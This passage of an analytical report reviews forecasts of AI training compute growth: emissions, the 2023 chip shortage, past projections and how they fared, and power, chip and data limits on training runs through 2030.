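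The same is true of the projection for 5 per cent error on ImageNet. A tax of $100 a tonne on 4.5 million tonnes of emissions would be $450 million, less than half a per cent of the $100 billion cost. On these numbers, a developer would run out of money long before the climate cost became a noticeable part of its spending. This strengthens the case that developers ought to use less energy, because their own costs give them little reason to.

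### The forecast that emissions would plateau

In 2022, Patterson and colleagues replied to the IEEE Spectrum essay, predicting that the total carbon footprint of training would plateau and then shrink before the end of the decade if everyone in the field adopted four practices that Google already followed. Their main example was a Transformer from 2017, trained on a P100 GPU in an average data centre. By 2021, Google could match its quality with 83 times less energy and 747 times less carbon.

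| Practice | Reduction between 2017 and 2021 |
|---|---|
| A more efficient model | 4.2-fold |
| Chips designed for machine learning | 13.7-fold |
| A data centre with less overhead | 1.4-fold |
| A location with cleaner electricity | about 9-fold |

GLaM, a Google model that came 18 months after GPT-3, scored better. Training GPT-3 had taken 2.8 times as much energy and emitted 14 times as much carbon. Machine learning stayed at 10 to 15 per cent of Google's total energy use in sample weeks from 2019, 2020 and 2021.

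Two of these gains can happen only once. A developer that has moved to a region with clean electricity cannot move there again, and a data centre that uses 10 per cent for overheads has little left to save. Chips can keep improving, but a 13.7-fold gain in four years is 1.9-fold a year. The compute used in the largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year, so at those rates their energy use more than doubles annually. More efficient models could have offset the difference, but developers used the efficiency to build more capable systems instead of reproducing old ones with less compute.

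Training Grok 4 took at least 38 times as much electricity as training GPT-3. Its 5e26 FLOP would take 70 million chip-hours on H100s running at their full 8-bit speed, and at up to 700 watts per chip, that comes to 49 million kilowatt-hours. At 40 per cent of full speed, the figure would be nearly a hundred times GPT-3's, before counting cooling or the rest of the servers. Emissions also depend on the source of the power, but they would have stayed at GPT-3's level only if Grok 4's electricity produced at most 1/38 as much carbon per kilowatt-hour.

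The evidence on emissions is mixed. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of 95 models from nine years, found no consistent rise within individual tasks and a fall in machine translation since 2019. This supports Patterson and colleagues' argument for tasks that stay the same. But *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) found that the impact of training had grown despite efforts to cut carbon. This is partly because companies often replace their chips, which saves electricity but adds emissions from manufacturing. Patterson and colleagues had left manufacturing out of their estimates, though they suspected it was the bigger problem.

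The forecast has until 2030 to come true, but so far it has been wrong for the largest runs. Patterson and colleagues, like Thompson and colleagues, made their forecast conditional, and a defender could say that the field never fully adopted the four practices it depended on. If so, the forecast described what was possible but gave readers little idea of what developers would do.

### Efficiency as a reason to keep growing

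Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, restated the environmental argument from nearly the opposite premise to Thompson's. They expect no natural end to the growth. They argue that past demand for each new use of computing eventually levelled off, so efficiency gains could keep total energy use steady. Data centres used only about 6 per cent more electricity in 2018 than in 2010 while performing 550 per cent more computation, a comparison that Patterson and colleagues had also used.

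Wiesner and colleagues think that reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, break this pattern. These models keep improving with more computation, both in training and in use, and reinforcement learning makes them less dependent on human-written text. Developers would therefore use any gain in efficiency to run more computation. Economists call this a rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons described an example in 1865, when he observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

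They expect neither costs nor efficiency to stop the growth, so they want governments to limit it. They propose caps on data centres' energy use and taxes that reflect environmental damage. They also suggest reserving the most compute-intensive AI for purposes such as cancer research, and restricting it for uses such as holiday planning and advertising. These recommendations do not depend on a forecast that growth will stall.

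So far, the record fits their premise better than it fits the forecasts of 2020 to 2022. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 1e26 FLOP each, but its spending on compute still rose about fourfold a year. Their description of demand as "virtually unbounded" goes too far, however, because demand can grow only as fast as revenue and investment allow. A fall in either would slow it, even without a cap or tax.

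## Did the chip shortage of 2023 limit the largest models?

In 2023, demand for AI chips exceeded supply. The shortage delayed products and probably postponed the first training runs clearly larger than GPT-4 by some months, but it did not cap the size of models. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold that year, and by July 2025 xAI had trained Grok 4 with about 25 times GPT-4's compute.

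### What was scarce

Buyers most wanted Nvidia's H100 chip, whose parts come from several factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two.

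TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors on 20 July 2023 that the company had no trouble making processors but could not package enough of them (*Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2023). TSMC had room to make more. Demand for other chips was so weak that it expected its revenue to fall by about 10 per cent that year, and it was trimming its capital spending.

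In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed the shortage on a sudden threefold rise in demand for CoWoS, the company's advanced packaging process, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023). Other packaging companies offered similar processes but were slow to expand. Analysts cited in Shilov's *TSMC* (AnandTech, 2023) said these companies earned too little on the work to justify the risk, since a mistake in advanced packaging can ruin several processors and eight stacks of memory, compared with one chip in ordinary packaging.

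The evidence that memory limited production in 2023 is weaker. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes processors, packaging and memory as all in tight supply since 2023, but TSMC blamed only packaging at the time, and Epoch AI's quarterly component figures start in 2024.

### What people predicted

Wei expected the packaging shortage to ease towards the end of 2024, and TSMC planned to double its CoWoS capacity that year. In September, Liu said TSMC was meeting about 80 per cent of its customers' needs and that the shortage would last another year and a half, until about March 2025. Epoch AI later found that packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025 and that the shortage eased as TSMC expanded. Liu's date was about right, and Wei's was a few months early.

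OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made two sets of remarks that many people took as forecasts about model size. In April 2023 he told an audience at MIT that "we're at the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models", according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023). He argued that developers should aim for capability, whatever the number of parameters, and compared the race for more parameters to the old race for faster clock speeds in computer chips. He did not mention a chip shortage. The Decoder reported that he also said parameter counts might keep growing.

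In May, Altman met about 20 developers in London. One of them, the startup founder Raza Habib, published an account of the meeting, *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, which he later withdrew at OpenAI's request. In the surviving copy, Habib (2023) wrote that larger models still performed better, but that OpenAI could not keep making them millions of times bigger every few years. He expected them to double or triple in size each year instead.

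*A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023), a Fortune article based on Habib's post, reported that future models would be only two or three times bigger than GPT-4. This turned the growth rate Habib had described into a ceiling on model size.

Whether Altman was right depends on what "size" means. If it means parameters, he was right that growth would slow, and it slowed more than he predicted. Epoch AI estimates from GPT-4o's speed and price that it had about an eighth as many parameters as GPT-4, though the estimate could be off by a factor of two. If it means training compute, his rate was too low. Doubling or tripling every year from GPT-4 would have produced a training run 5 to 13 times as large by July 2025. Grok 4's run was about 25 times as large, which is fourfold growth a year.

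### Delayed products

The chip shortages Habib listed all affected products or services. OpenAI's developer API was slow and unreliable. Most customers could not get the 32,000-token version of GPT-4, and access to fine-tuning and private copies of models was limited. Image input, which OpenAI had demonstrated in March, would have to wait until 2024, when more GPUs would be running.

OpenAI lost business because of these delays, and Kahn noted that they gave Google and smaller rivals time to catch up. But the delays are weak evidence about how large a training run a company could do, because a training run occupies a fixed number of chips for a few months, while serving needs more chips with every new user. ChatGPT was gaining users very quickly.

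The same thing happened two years later. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that OpenAI had models better than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them, according to Fortune (2025). If so, OpenAI had enough chips to train those models but too few to run them for the public.

A shortage of chips for serving models can still affect training indirectly. A smaller model needs fewer chips to answer each question, so a company short of chips has a reason to train one. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, fits this explanation, although OpenAI would have wanted a cheaper and faster model even if chips had been plentiful.

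### Record growth during a shortage

In a shortage, buyers want more than sellers can deliver, but deliveries can still grow quickly. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates show how fast deliveries grew.

| Quarter | H100s delivered | All Nvidia AI chips and Google TPUs, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2022 | 32,000 | 91,000 |
| January to March 2023 | 57,000 | 117,000 |
| April to June 2023 | 151,000 | 245,000 |
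| July to September 2023 | 260,000 | 394,000 |
| October to December 2023 | 422,000 | 534,000 |

The totals in the last column rose 5.9-fold in a year. The Google figure for late 2022 is incomplete, but the total for Nvidia's chips alone rose almost as much, 5.8-fold.

Only part of this growth came from more chips. Nvidia delivered about 174,000 AI chips in the last quarter of 2022 and 466,000 a year later, 2.7 times as many. The rest came from the switch from the A100 to the H100, which is about three times as fast. Each chip TSMC packaged therefore provided much more computing power, which softened the effect of the packaging bottleneck.

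Liu's 80 per cent gives a rough idea of the overall size of the shortage. Meeting every customer's needs would have taken 25 per cent more chips, which is about six weeks of growth when deliveries are rising sixfold a year. The true gap may have been larger, because some buyers had probably given up on ordering, or smaller, because customers who fear a shortage tend to order more than they need.

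Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates these figures from company accounts, disclosures and press reports. Most of the 90 per cent intervals span about a factor of two. Epoch AI counts chips when the maker delivers them, and it may be months more before they are in use in a data centre.

Growth in computing capacity has since slowed to about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI notes that signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Capacity grew much faster in the year of the shortage than in the years after it, because 2023 brought both a new chip three times as fast as its predecessor and a sudden rush of orders.

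### Who got the chips

Google and Nvidia delivered about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2023. Roughly 15 per cent of this was Google's own TPUs, and 11 per cent was A800s and H800s, the versions of Nvidia's chips made for China. Most of the rest was H100s.

Google did not have to wait for Nvidia's chips because it had its own TPUs, although these competed with Nvidia's for TSMC's packaging capacity. It announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, at the height of the shortage, and the model's training compute kept pace with fourfold annual growth from GPT-3. Meta obtained enough of Nvidia's H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024.

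New companies could also get chips during the shortage. In April 2023, Meyer mentioned reports that Elon Musk had founded an AI company and bought thousands of Nvidia GPUs. That company, xAI, had a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents by September 2024. In February 2025 it released Grok 3, the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimated training compute above 1e26 FLOP. A company that began buying chips during the shortage therefore overtook established labs in training compute in less than two years, which would have been very unlikely if scarce supply had fixed the ranking of labs.

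By May 2024 the shortage was easing for mid-sized buyers. Patel and Nishball (2024) wrote in *OpenAI Is Doomed?* that H100 rental prices were falling every month and that medium-sized clusters were becoming much easier to get. Large technology companies were still the biggest buyers, but the number of other buyers was growing.

### Was the gap after GPT-4 caused by chips?

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no known training run passed 1e26 FLOP until Grok 3, 23 months later. At the 4.2-fold annual growth trend from GPT-3, the largest runs would have reached that level around June 2024, about eight months before Grok 3. In January 2025, just before Grok 3, the trend was between 2.5 and 5 times higher than the compute of the largest known run.

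In *100,000 H100 Clusters* (June 2024), Patel and Nishball attributed the gap to chips. They agreed with people who felt that AI had stagnated since GPT-4, but argued that this was only because no company had been able to put much more compute into a single model.

The delivery figures partly support them. A training run of 1e26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic needs about 32,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed for three months. The table compares this with the number of H100s that Nvidia had delivered to all customers by each date.

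| Date | H100s delivered so far | Share needed for a run of 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 39,000 | 83 per cent |
| March 2023 | 95,000 | 34 per cent |
| June 2023 | 246,000 | 13 per cent |
| September 2023 | 506,000 | 6 per cent |
| December 2023 | 928,000 | 3 per cent |

A training run of this size in early 2023 would have required one company to have a third of all the H100s in the world. A100s were more plentiful, but the run would have taken about 100,000 of them, roughly a seventh of what Nvidia sold in 2022. The limited chip supply therefore made such a run impractical until about the middle of 2023.

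By the end of 2023, the chip shortage no longer limited the largest models. A lab that had 32,000 H100s in December 2023 could have installed them, trained for three months and released a model in the second half of 2024. Collecting that many chips in one place with enough power and fast connections was still hard, and took longer than making them. The shortage probably accounts for some of the eight months, but the figures are not enough to determine how many.

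The remaining delay may have been a choice. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes labs that spent heavily on experiments and more efficient methods before committing to a long and expensive run. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits this account. It came out in early 2025, when H100s had been easier to get for almost a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it took about 3.4e25 FLOP, less than twice GPT-4's compute. The estimate is loose, ranging from 1.1e25 to 1e26 FLOP.

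The gap between the largest training runs and the earlier trend is moderate evidence that chip supply delayed those runs, but poor evidence that it limited their size. Grok 4 brought the largest runs back to the trend by July 2025, whereas a real limit on supply would have kept them permanently below it.

### How fast supply can expand

Lohn and Musser's calculation for CSET assumed constant annual chip production, and the 2023 shortage shows why that assumption works only for short periods. Epoch AI points out that production grows only as fast as its slowest part, so the growth rate depends on which part is scarce.

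| Part of the supply chain | What happened or is expected | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| More packaging, mostly in existing plants | TSMC was expanding by July 2023, and the shortage eased during 2025 | about two years |
| A new packaging plant | TSMC announced a $2.9 billion plant in 2023, reportedly due to open in 2027 | about four years |
| A gigawatt-scale data centre | Epoch AI's estimate from recent projects | about two years |
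| High-bandwidth memory | The main bottleneck from 2025, expected to last through 2027 | almost three years |
| Processors from existing factories | AI companies outbid makers of phones and computers | less than the time to build a factory |
| Processors from a new factory | TSMC began building in Arizona in April 2021 and in 2023 postponed production to 2025 | about four years |

The Arizona figure is probably too high for the industry as a whole, because TSMC blamed the delay on a lack of skilled workers to install equipment there.

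AI companies were lucky in 2023 that TSMC could expand production of the scarce part fairly quickly. They also had a lot of room to take processors from other buyers. Epoch AI found that even in 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processors. As their share of processors grows, there are fewer left to take from other buyers, and Epoch AI expects processors to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

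Suppliers also have to decide how much to build years before they know the demand. In July 2023 TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI processors would grow by close to 50 per cent a year for five years. The four designers' spending on chip components, which includes memory that TSMC does not make, rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Liu had warned investors against extrapolating the "short-term frenzy". His view was reasonable at the time, and it also gave TSMC grounds to build cautiously.

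In May 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing. Its paper *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* said demand had outgrown many manufacturers' forecasts and that new factories would take years. Six months later, Epoch AI still estimated that the computing power sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year.

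## Did forecasts of continued growth do better?

Analysts who expected growth to continue did better than the stall forecasters only when they used an up-to-date growth rate. In 2018 Greg Brockman of OpenAI forecast a pace at which the largest training run of mid-2023 would have used about a thousand times as much compute as GPT-4. Later projections from Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and the median forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, missed by a factor of about six or less, some too high and some too low.

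### Brockman's testimony

On 26 June 2018 Brockman told two House subcommittees that OpenAI expected the trend in AI compute, which it then estimated as a doubling every three and a half months, to last five more years. According to the hearing record, he said this would take "only today's proven hardware technologies". He compared the growth to a phone battery whose life goes from one day to 800 years and then, five years later, to 100 million years.

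Five years at that pace is 17 doublings, or growth of about 145,000-fold, and the battery comparison gives 125,000-fold. Starting from AlphaGo Zero's 1.6e23 FLOP, either figure implies a run of about 2e28 FLOP by mid-2023. GPT-4, the largest run known at that date, took about 2e25. AlphaGo Zero was an outlier, so starting from the trend line is more favorable to the forecast. The trend line stood at about 200 petaFLOPS-days in mid-2018 and would have reached 2.5e27 FLOP five years later, which is still more than 100 times GPT-4's compute and five times Grok 4's.

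Nobody could have carried out the larger run. At the speed Lohn and Musser assumed, it would have occupied 18 million A100 chips for three months, equivalent to about 6 million H100s. Nvidia and Google delivered 1.3 million H100-equivalents in all of 2023. At Amazon's prices that year, the run would have cost roughly $60 billion to $160 billion. Brockman later testified in court that OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on all its computing in 2026, up from about $30 million in 2017 (Quartz, 2026). Even after growing about 1,700-fold, OpenAI's yearly spending would still be less than his forecast implied for one run in 2023.

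In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman was a little more cautious. He repeated that OpenAI expected the trend to continue, but his five-year claim was only that current methods allowed "substantial increases in compute each year". That claim held up fairly well. GPT-4 took about 125 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, although nearly all the growth came after 2020. Brockman was also right that growth would not need quantum or optical computers. He expected much of it to come from more than 45 start-ups designing AI chips, but the best-known large training runs that followed used chips from Nvidia and Google.

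### Epoch AI's 2022 projection

In 2022 Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI redid Carey's calculation with a doubling time of six months, which they had measured across notable models. They described three scenarios for how long that pace could last before growth fell back towards Moore's law.

| Scenario | Time for compute to become ten times cheaper | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast growth lasts | Weight |
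|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | almost none | about 8 years | 75 per cent |
| Middle | 7 years | 3 | about 12 years | 20 per cent |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 | about 18 years | 5 per cent |

Carey's figures for a government (a starting cost of $10 million and a cap of $200 billion) reproduce these results. With compute growing by 0.60 orders of magnitude a year, the formula gives 8.3, 9.4 and 12.2 years, and the allowance for specialised chips raises the last two to about 12 and 18. Fast growth therefore lasted until about 2030 even in the bearish scenario. The weights were the researchers' own best guesses, and they invited readers to substitute others.

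They then simulated 10,000 paths for the largest training run. The median for 2025 was 8e25 FLOP, with an upper bound of 1.4e26. Grok 4, released that year, took about 5e26 FLOP, which is six times the median, nearly four times the upper bound, and roughly equal to the lower bound for 2030.

The accuracy of the projection depends on which part of 2025 it refers to, but it gives no month. In January 2025, the largest known run was still Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5e25 FLOP, close to the projected median. At the projected growth rate, the median would rise to 1.6e26 FLOP by July, a third of Grok 4's training compute.

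The range was too narrow in either case. The simulations allowed for uncertainty about the growth rate and the reversion date, but not for a single company choosing to train something far above the trend, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. Most of the simulated uncertainty was also on the low side, because an early reversion could slow growth but nothing in the model could speed it up much.

Epoch AI called the results "projections, not predictions" and did not expect them to be especially accurate. The main reason it gave was that Moore's law might break down over the next few decades. That would have made the projections too high, but so far they have been too low.

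The model also contains a small error. The researchers wanted the fast and slow growth rates to have equal weight at the reversion date, but their formula gives the fast rate a weight of 0.61 then. The weights become equal only after 1.18 times the intended period, so a reversion intended for eight years ahead happens after about nine and a half. This barely affects the figures for 2025.

### The CNAS projection

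Scharre's CNAS report *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) started from GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP in 2022 and assumed that compute would double every seven months. He published one projection with no limits and another in which spending growth slowed gradually and chips stopped improving by 2035. In the second, the doubling time for costs grew by 1.5 months each year, a figure he called arbitrary.

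| Year | Straight extrapolation | Cost | With limits on spending and chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.3e26 FLOP | $280 million | 1.8e26 FLOP | $220 million |
| 2027 | 8.0e27 FLOP | $3.6 billion | 2.6e27 FLOP | $1.2 billion |
| 2030 | 2.8e29 FLOP | $50 billion | 1.9e28 FLOP | $4.3 billion |

Both figures for 2024 were too high. No model in Epoch AI's data passed 1e26 FLOP that year, so the straight extrapolation overshot by a factor of at least 2.3, and by nearly five if Gemini Ultra was still the largest run. Actual training compute had almost caught up by July 2025, when doubling every seven months from mid-2022 would have given 7e26 FLOP, about 1.5 times what Grok 4 used.

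Since then the gap has widened again, at least among known runs. The same line passes 2.4e27 FLOP in mid-2026, when Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest run. Matching the unlimited figure for 2027 would take a model trained with 16 times Grok 4's compute, and matching the figure with limits would take five times.

Epoch AI also extrapolated the growth in the number of very large models, projecting about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 projection can soon be checked, and Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold makes it look less likely to be met.

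### Forecasts on Metaculus

In January 2021 Metaculus, which combines forecasts from volunteers, opened a question called *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, with several dates. The median forecast for January 2022 was about 17,000 petaFLOPS-days, and the actual figure was 13,500. For February 2023 the median was about 57,000, and the actual figure was 31,700. The forecasts were therefore too high by factors of 1.3 and 1.8. The two medians imply growth of roughly threefold a year, which was a good estimate given that the largest run had barely grown in the previous three years.

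The second score reflects what companies had published by the question's date. The forecasters overestimated the largest published training run but underestimated the largest run that had taken place. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022 but did not announce it until March 2023, a month after the question's date. GPT-4 used an estimated 243,000 petaFLOPS-days, which was four times the median forecast and twice the 75th percentile.

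The question belonged to a tournament that Open Philanthropy funded. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed 69 of the tournament's 111 questions and found that forecasters had overestimated progress on compute and underestimated progress on benchmarks. This is weak evidence of a general bias towards expecting compute growth, because most of the compute questions concerned supercomputers or the price of graphics cards, and Prieto doubted that the supercomputer figures had much to do with AI. The forecasters' worst error on hardware concerned graphics performance per dollar in January 2022, which was about a third of what they had expected because a shortage had raised prices.

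On cost, by contrast, forecasters guessed too low. The first result for Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* was $178 million, above the median forecast of $128 million but within the middle half of the forecasts. Metaculus (2024) also asked whether the US government would find that a company had trained a model with more than 1e26 FLOP before 2026, and forecasters put the chance at 90 per cent. Metaculus annulled the question in January 2025, so it is not evidence for either side, but Grok 3 passed 1e26 FLOP the following month.

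The next test is whether anyone trains a model with 1e27 FLOP before June 2027, a question on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site. The question's rules give developers' own statements priority over Epoch AI's estimates, which could determine how it resolves after Anthropic's disclosure.

### How the errors compare

The table sets these forecasts beside the two stall forecasts that named an amount of money.

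| Forecast | Forecast value | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, 2018, for mid-2023 | 2e28 FLOP | 2e25 FLOP | about 1,000 times too high |
| Metaculus, 2021, for January 2022 | 1.5e24 FLOP | 1.2e24 FLOP | 1.3 times too high |
| Metaculus, 2021, for February 2023 | 4.9e24 FLOP | 2.7e24 FLOP published | 1.8 times too high |
| Epoch AI, 2022, for 2025 | 8e25 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP | 6 times too low |
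| Scharre, 2024, for 2024 | 2.3e26 FLOP | less than 1e26 FLOP | at least 2.3 times too high |
| Pesenti, 2019, ceiling on one run | less than $100 million | $300 million to $740 million (Grok 4) | at least 3 times too low |
| Superforecasters, 2022, for end of 2024 | $35 million | at least $80 million at cloud prices | at least 2 times too low |

Most of the forecasters who predicted a stall because of cost are missing from this comparison because they gave only an end date for the 3.4-month doubling trend. If their forecasts are taken to mean that compute would grow at the pace of Moore's law after GPT-3, they would have been nearly 300 times too low by July 2025, whereas Brockman's forecast was too high.

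Brockman and his critics both started from OpenAI's measured growth rate. Brockman extended it for five years, and his critics calculated what that would cost. They disagreed about how long the growth would last, but in 2018 neither side had data showing that it had already stopped. Carey had the better argument because he considered whether anyone could afford to sustain that rate.

The same method gives a very different answer with a corrected growth rate. The table shows the results of Carey's formula for a starting cost of $10 million and his slower rate of price decline.

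| Compute doubles every | Years to reach $20 billion | Years to reach $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 months | 6.4 | 8.3 |

A budget ten times as large lets growth continue one year longer at the old rate and two years longer at the new one. Switching from the old rate to the new one adds three or four years with either budget. The growth rate has an even larger effect on the projected size of runs. If compute had doubled every 3.5 months from AlphaGo Zero's level, it would have reached 2.7e30 FLOP by July 2025, more than 5,000 times the compute used for Grok 4. Doubling every six months would have produced 2.6e27 FLOP, about five times Grok 4's compute. No run came near either budget.

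Scharre makes the same point about cost projections. Doubling the assumed cost of GPT-4 only doubles every later figure, while an error in the growth rate compounds. His 95 per cent interval for the doubling time of compute, 5.7 to 8.6 months, gives a twelvefold range for 2027, from 2.6e27 to 3.1e28 FLOP.

However, the accuracy of such a forecast depends on which models are used to measure the growth rate. Epoch AI's researchers had also found that the compute used to train the very largest models was doubling every 9.9 months. If they had used that rate from the same starting point, they would have projected about 2e25 FLOP for July 2025, about a twentieth of what Grok 4 used. They used the rate for the whole field instead, and it predicted the largest runs better.

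### The comparison with Moore's law

People who dismiss new stall forecasts often point to Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, and that pace roughly held for decades while engineers repeatedly predicted its end. Manufacturers now use light to print features measured in tens of nanometres, though many people once believed they could not go much below a micrometre.

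But one of the law's main benefits did end. For decades, engineers could lower a transistor's voltage as they shrank it, so a chip with more and faster transistors ran no hotter. By the mid-2000s transistors were so small that they leaked current, and the voltage could not fall much further. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 1,000 in 2000 and 3,800 in 2004. That October, Intel cancelled a 4,000-megahertz version. Twenty years later the fastest desktop chips reached about 6,000 megahertz, whereas the pace of the 1990s would have taken them past 3 million.

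Transistor counts kept rising, and designers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip. Old programs no longer sped up automatically, and programmers had to divide each program's work among the processors. Anyone who had learned to ignore all pessimism because the forecasts about transistors had failed would have been wrong about clock speed, which mattered most to ordinary software.

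Training compute may be going through a similar change. Anthropic's total spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year, while most of its 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. If other companies follow, computing budgets could keep growing for years after the largest training runs stop driving that growth. Whether a forecast was right would then depend on whether it was about total spending or the size of the largest run.

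### What a run of failed forecasts can prove

Suppose that several forecasts of the same kind have all failed. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough chance that the next one will fail too. After *n* failures and no successes, it is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, five failures in a row give an 86 per cent chance that the next stall forecast will also fail, and two give 75 per cent. The rule assumes that the forecasts are independent and alike, but these were neither. Garfinkel, the essay *On AI and Compute* and one team of superforecasters all relied on Carey, and Lohn and Musser started from the same OpenAI trend. The cost arguments therefore amount to one or two independent cases. Most of them were also correct about the trend they addressed, so the clearest failures are Pesenti and the superforecasters.

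Timing also distorts the record. The forecasts that can be checked in 2026 are mostly the ones that predicted trouble early, such as a stall in 2022, so the record includes too many failures. A forecast of a stall in 2030 could still prove right. This problem affects long-range forecasts in general. In its review of the superforecasters' tournament, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute could score only 38 of 172 questions, all of them short-term.

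People also remember confident predictions of a stall better than other forecasts, because after years of growth they are easy to find and entertaining to quote. Fewer people recall that Altman correctly predicted in 2023 that model parameter counts would stop growing so quickly, or that Brockman's error was far larger than Pesenti's. If training runs had stayed at the size of GPT-3, people would instead be quoting OpenAI's 2018 post as the failed forecast.

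Pesenti and the superforecasters both assumed that companies could not spend much more than they already were, and companies soon spent several times more. That is still a good reason to distrust a new forecast that bases its ceiling on current budgets. It is little reason to distrust a forecast based on power supply or chip factories, because how quickly a company can build a power station can't be inferred from how much it is willing to spend.

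The failure of past stall forecasts doesn't mean exponential growth can continue indefinitely. Scharre's straight extrapolation puts the cost of one training run at $600 billion in 2033 and $8 trillion in 2036, the latter about a quarter of what the US economy now produces in a year. Unless AI makes the economy grow far faster than it ever has, growth in spending on the largest run must slow before 2036, so a forecast of a slowdown will eventually be right.

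## How do today's arguments for a slowdown around 2030 compare with the old ones?

Today's arguments are better than the old ones in most respects. Analysts now measure growth across many models, allow for improvements in chips and supply, and calculate physical limits such as electricity supply instead of relying on a budget cap. They also make more modest claims, with most expecting growth in the largest training runs to slow between about 2027 and 2031 and hardly anyone expecting it to stop.

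Today's arguments can still contain two old mistakes. Some calculations start from a trend that may have ended in 2025, and it is easy to treat growth in the world's total stock of chips as a limit on a single training run.

### Four limits for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) is the most detailed study of the limits. It estimates the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade, and concludes that a run of about 2e29 FLOP, 400 times Grok 4's training compute, would probably be feasible.

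| Constraint | Estimated supply or cause | Largest run by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Latency | delays as signals pass through the model | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

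The range for the data limit is so wide because training compute rises with the square of the amount of text. At roughly 20 tokens per parameter and six operations per parameter per token, a data set of *D* tokens supports a training run of 6 × (*D*/20) × *D*, or 0.3*D*², operations. For 400 trillion tokens, that is about 5e28 FLOP, close to the lower figure in the table.

Latency matters because each training step takes a minimum amount of time no matter how many chips a developer has, and processing more text per step makes up for the delay only up to a point.

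Epoch AI expected power to become a constraint first. Its calculation started from Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts for its chips, supporting equipment and cooling. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. The researchers expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

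27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

They estimated that US data-centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with other uses taking 60 GW and AI the remaining 30 GW. The best-supplied company might have a third of the AI capacity and use 80 per cent of its share, about 8 GW, for one training run.

The margin between 5.6 and 8 GW depends on longer training runs. If the largest runs still took about 72 days, as Llama's did, a run of 2e29 FLOP would need 17 GW, twice the expected supply. With 8 GW, the company could train a model with about 1e29 FLOP in that time.

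The supply estimate, however, already looks low. It gives the leading company about 10 GW in total by 2030, but OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI may fall short, since it ended 2025 with 1.9 GW. But it had tripled its capacity in each of the previous two years.

The researchers took their growth rates partly from electricity companies' forecasts, which reflected the demand those companies expected in 2024. This is a mild form of the mistake Lohn and Musser made when they held chip production constant. Epoch AI called its estimate "arguably conservative" and noted that a company willing to pay for new gas or solar plants could get much more power within three to five years.

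### The 2025 update

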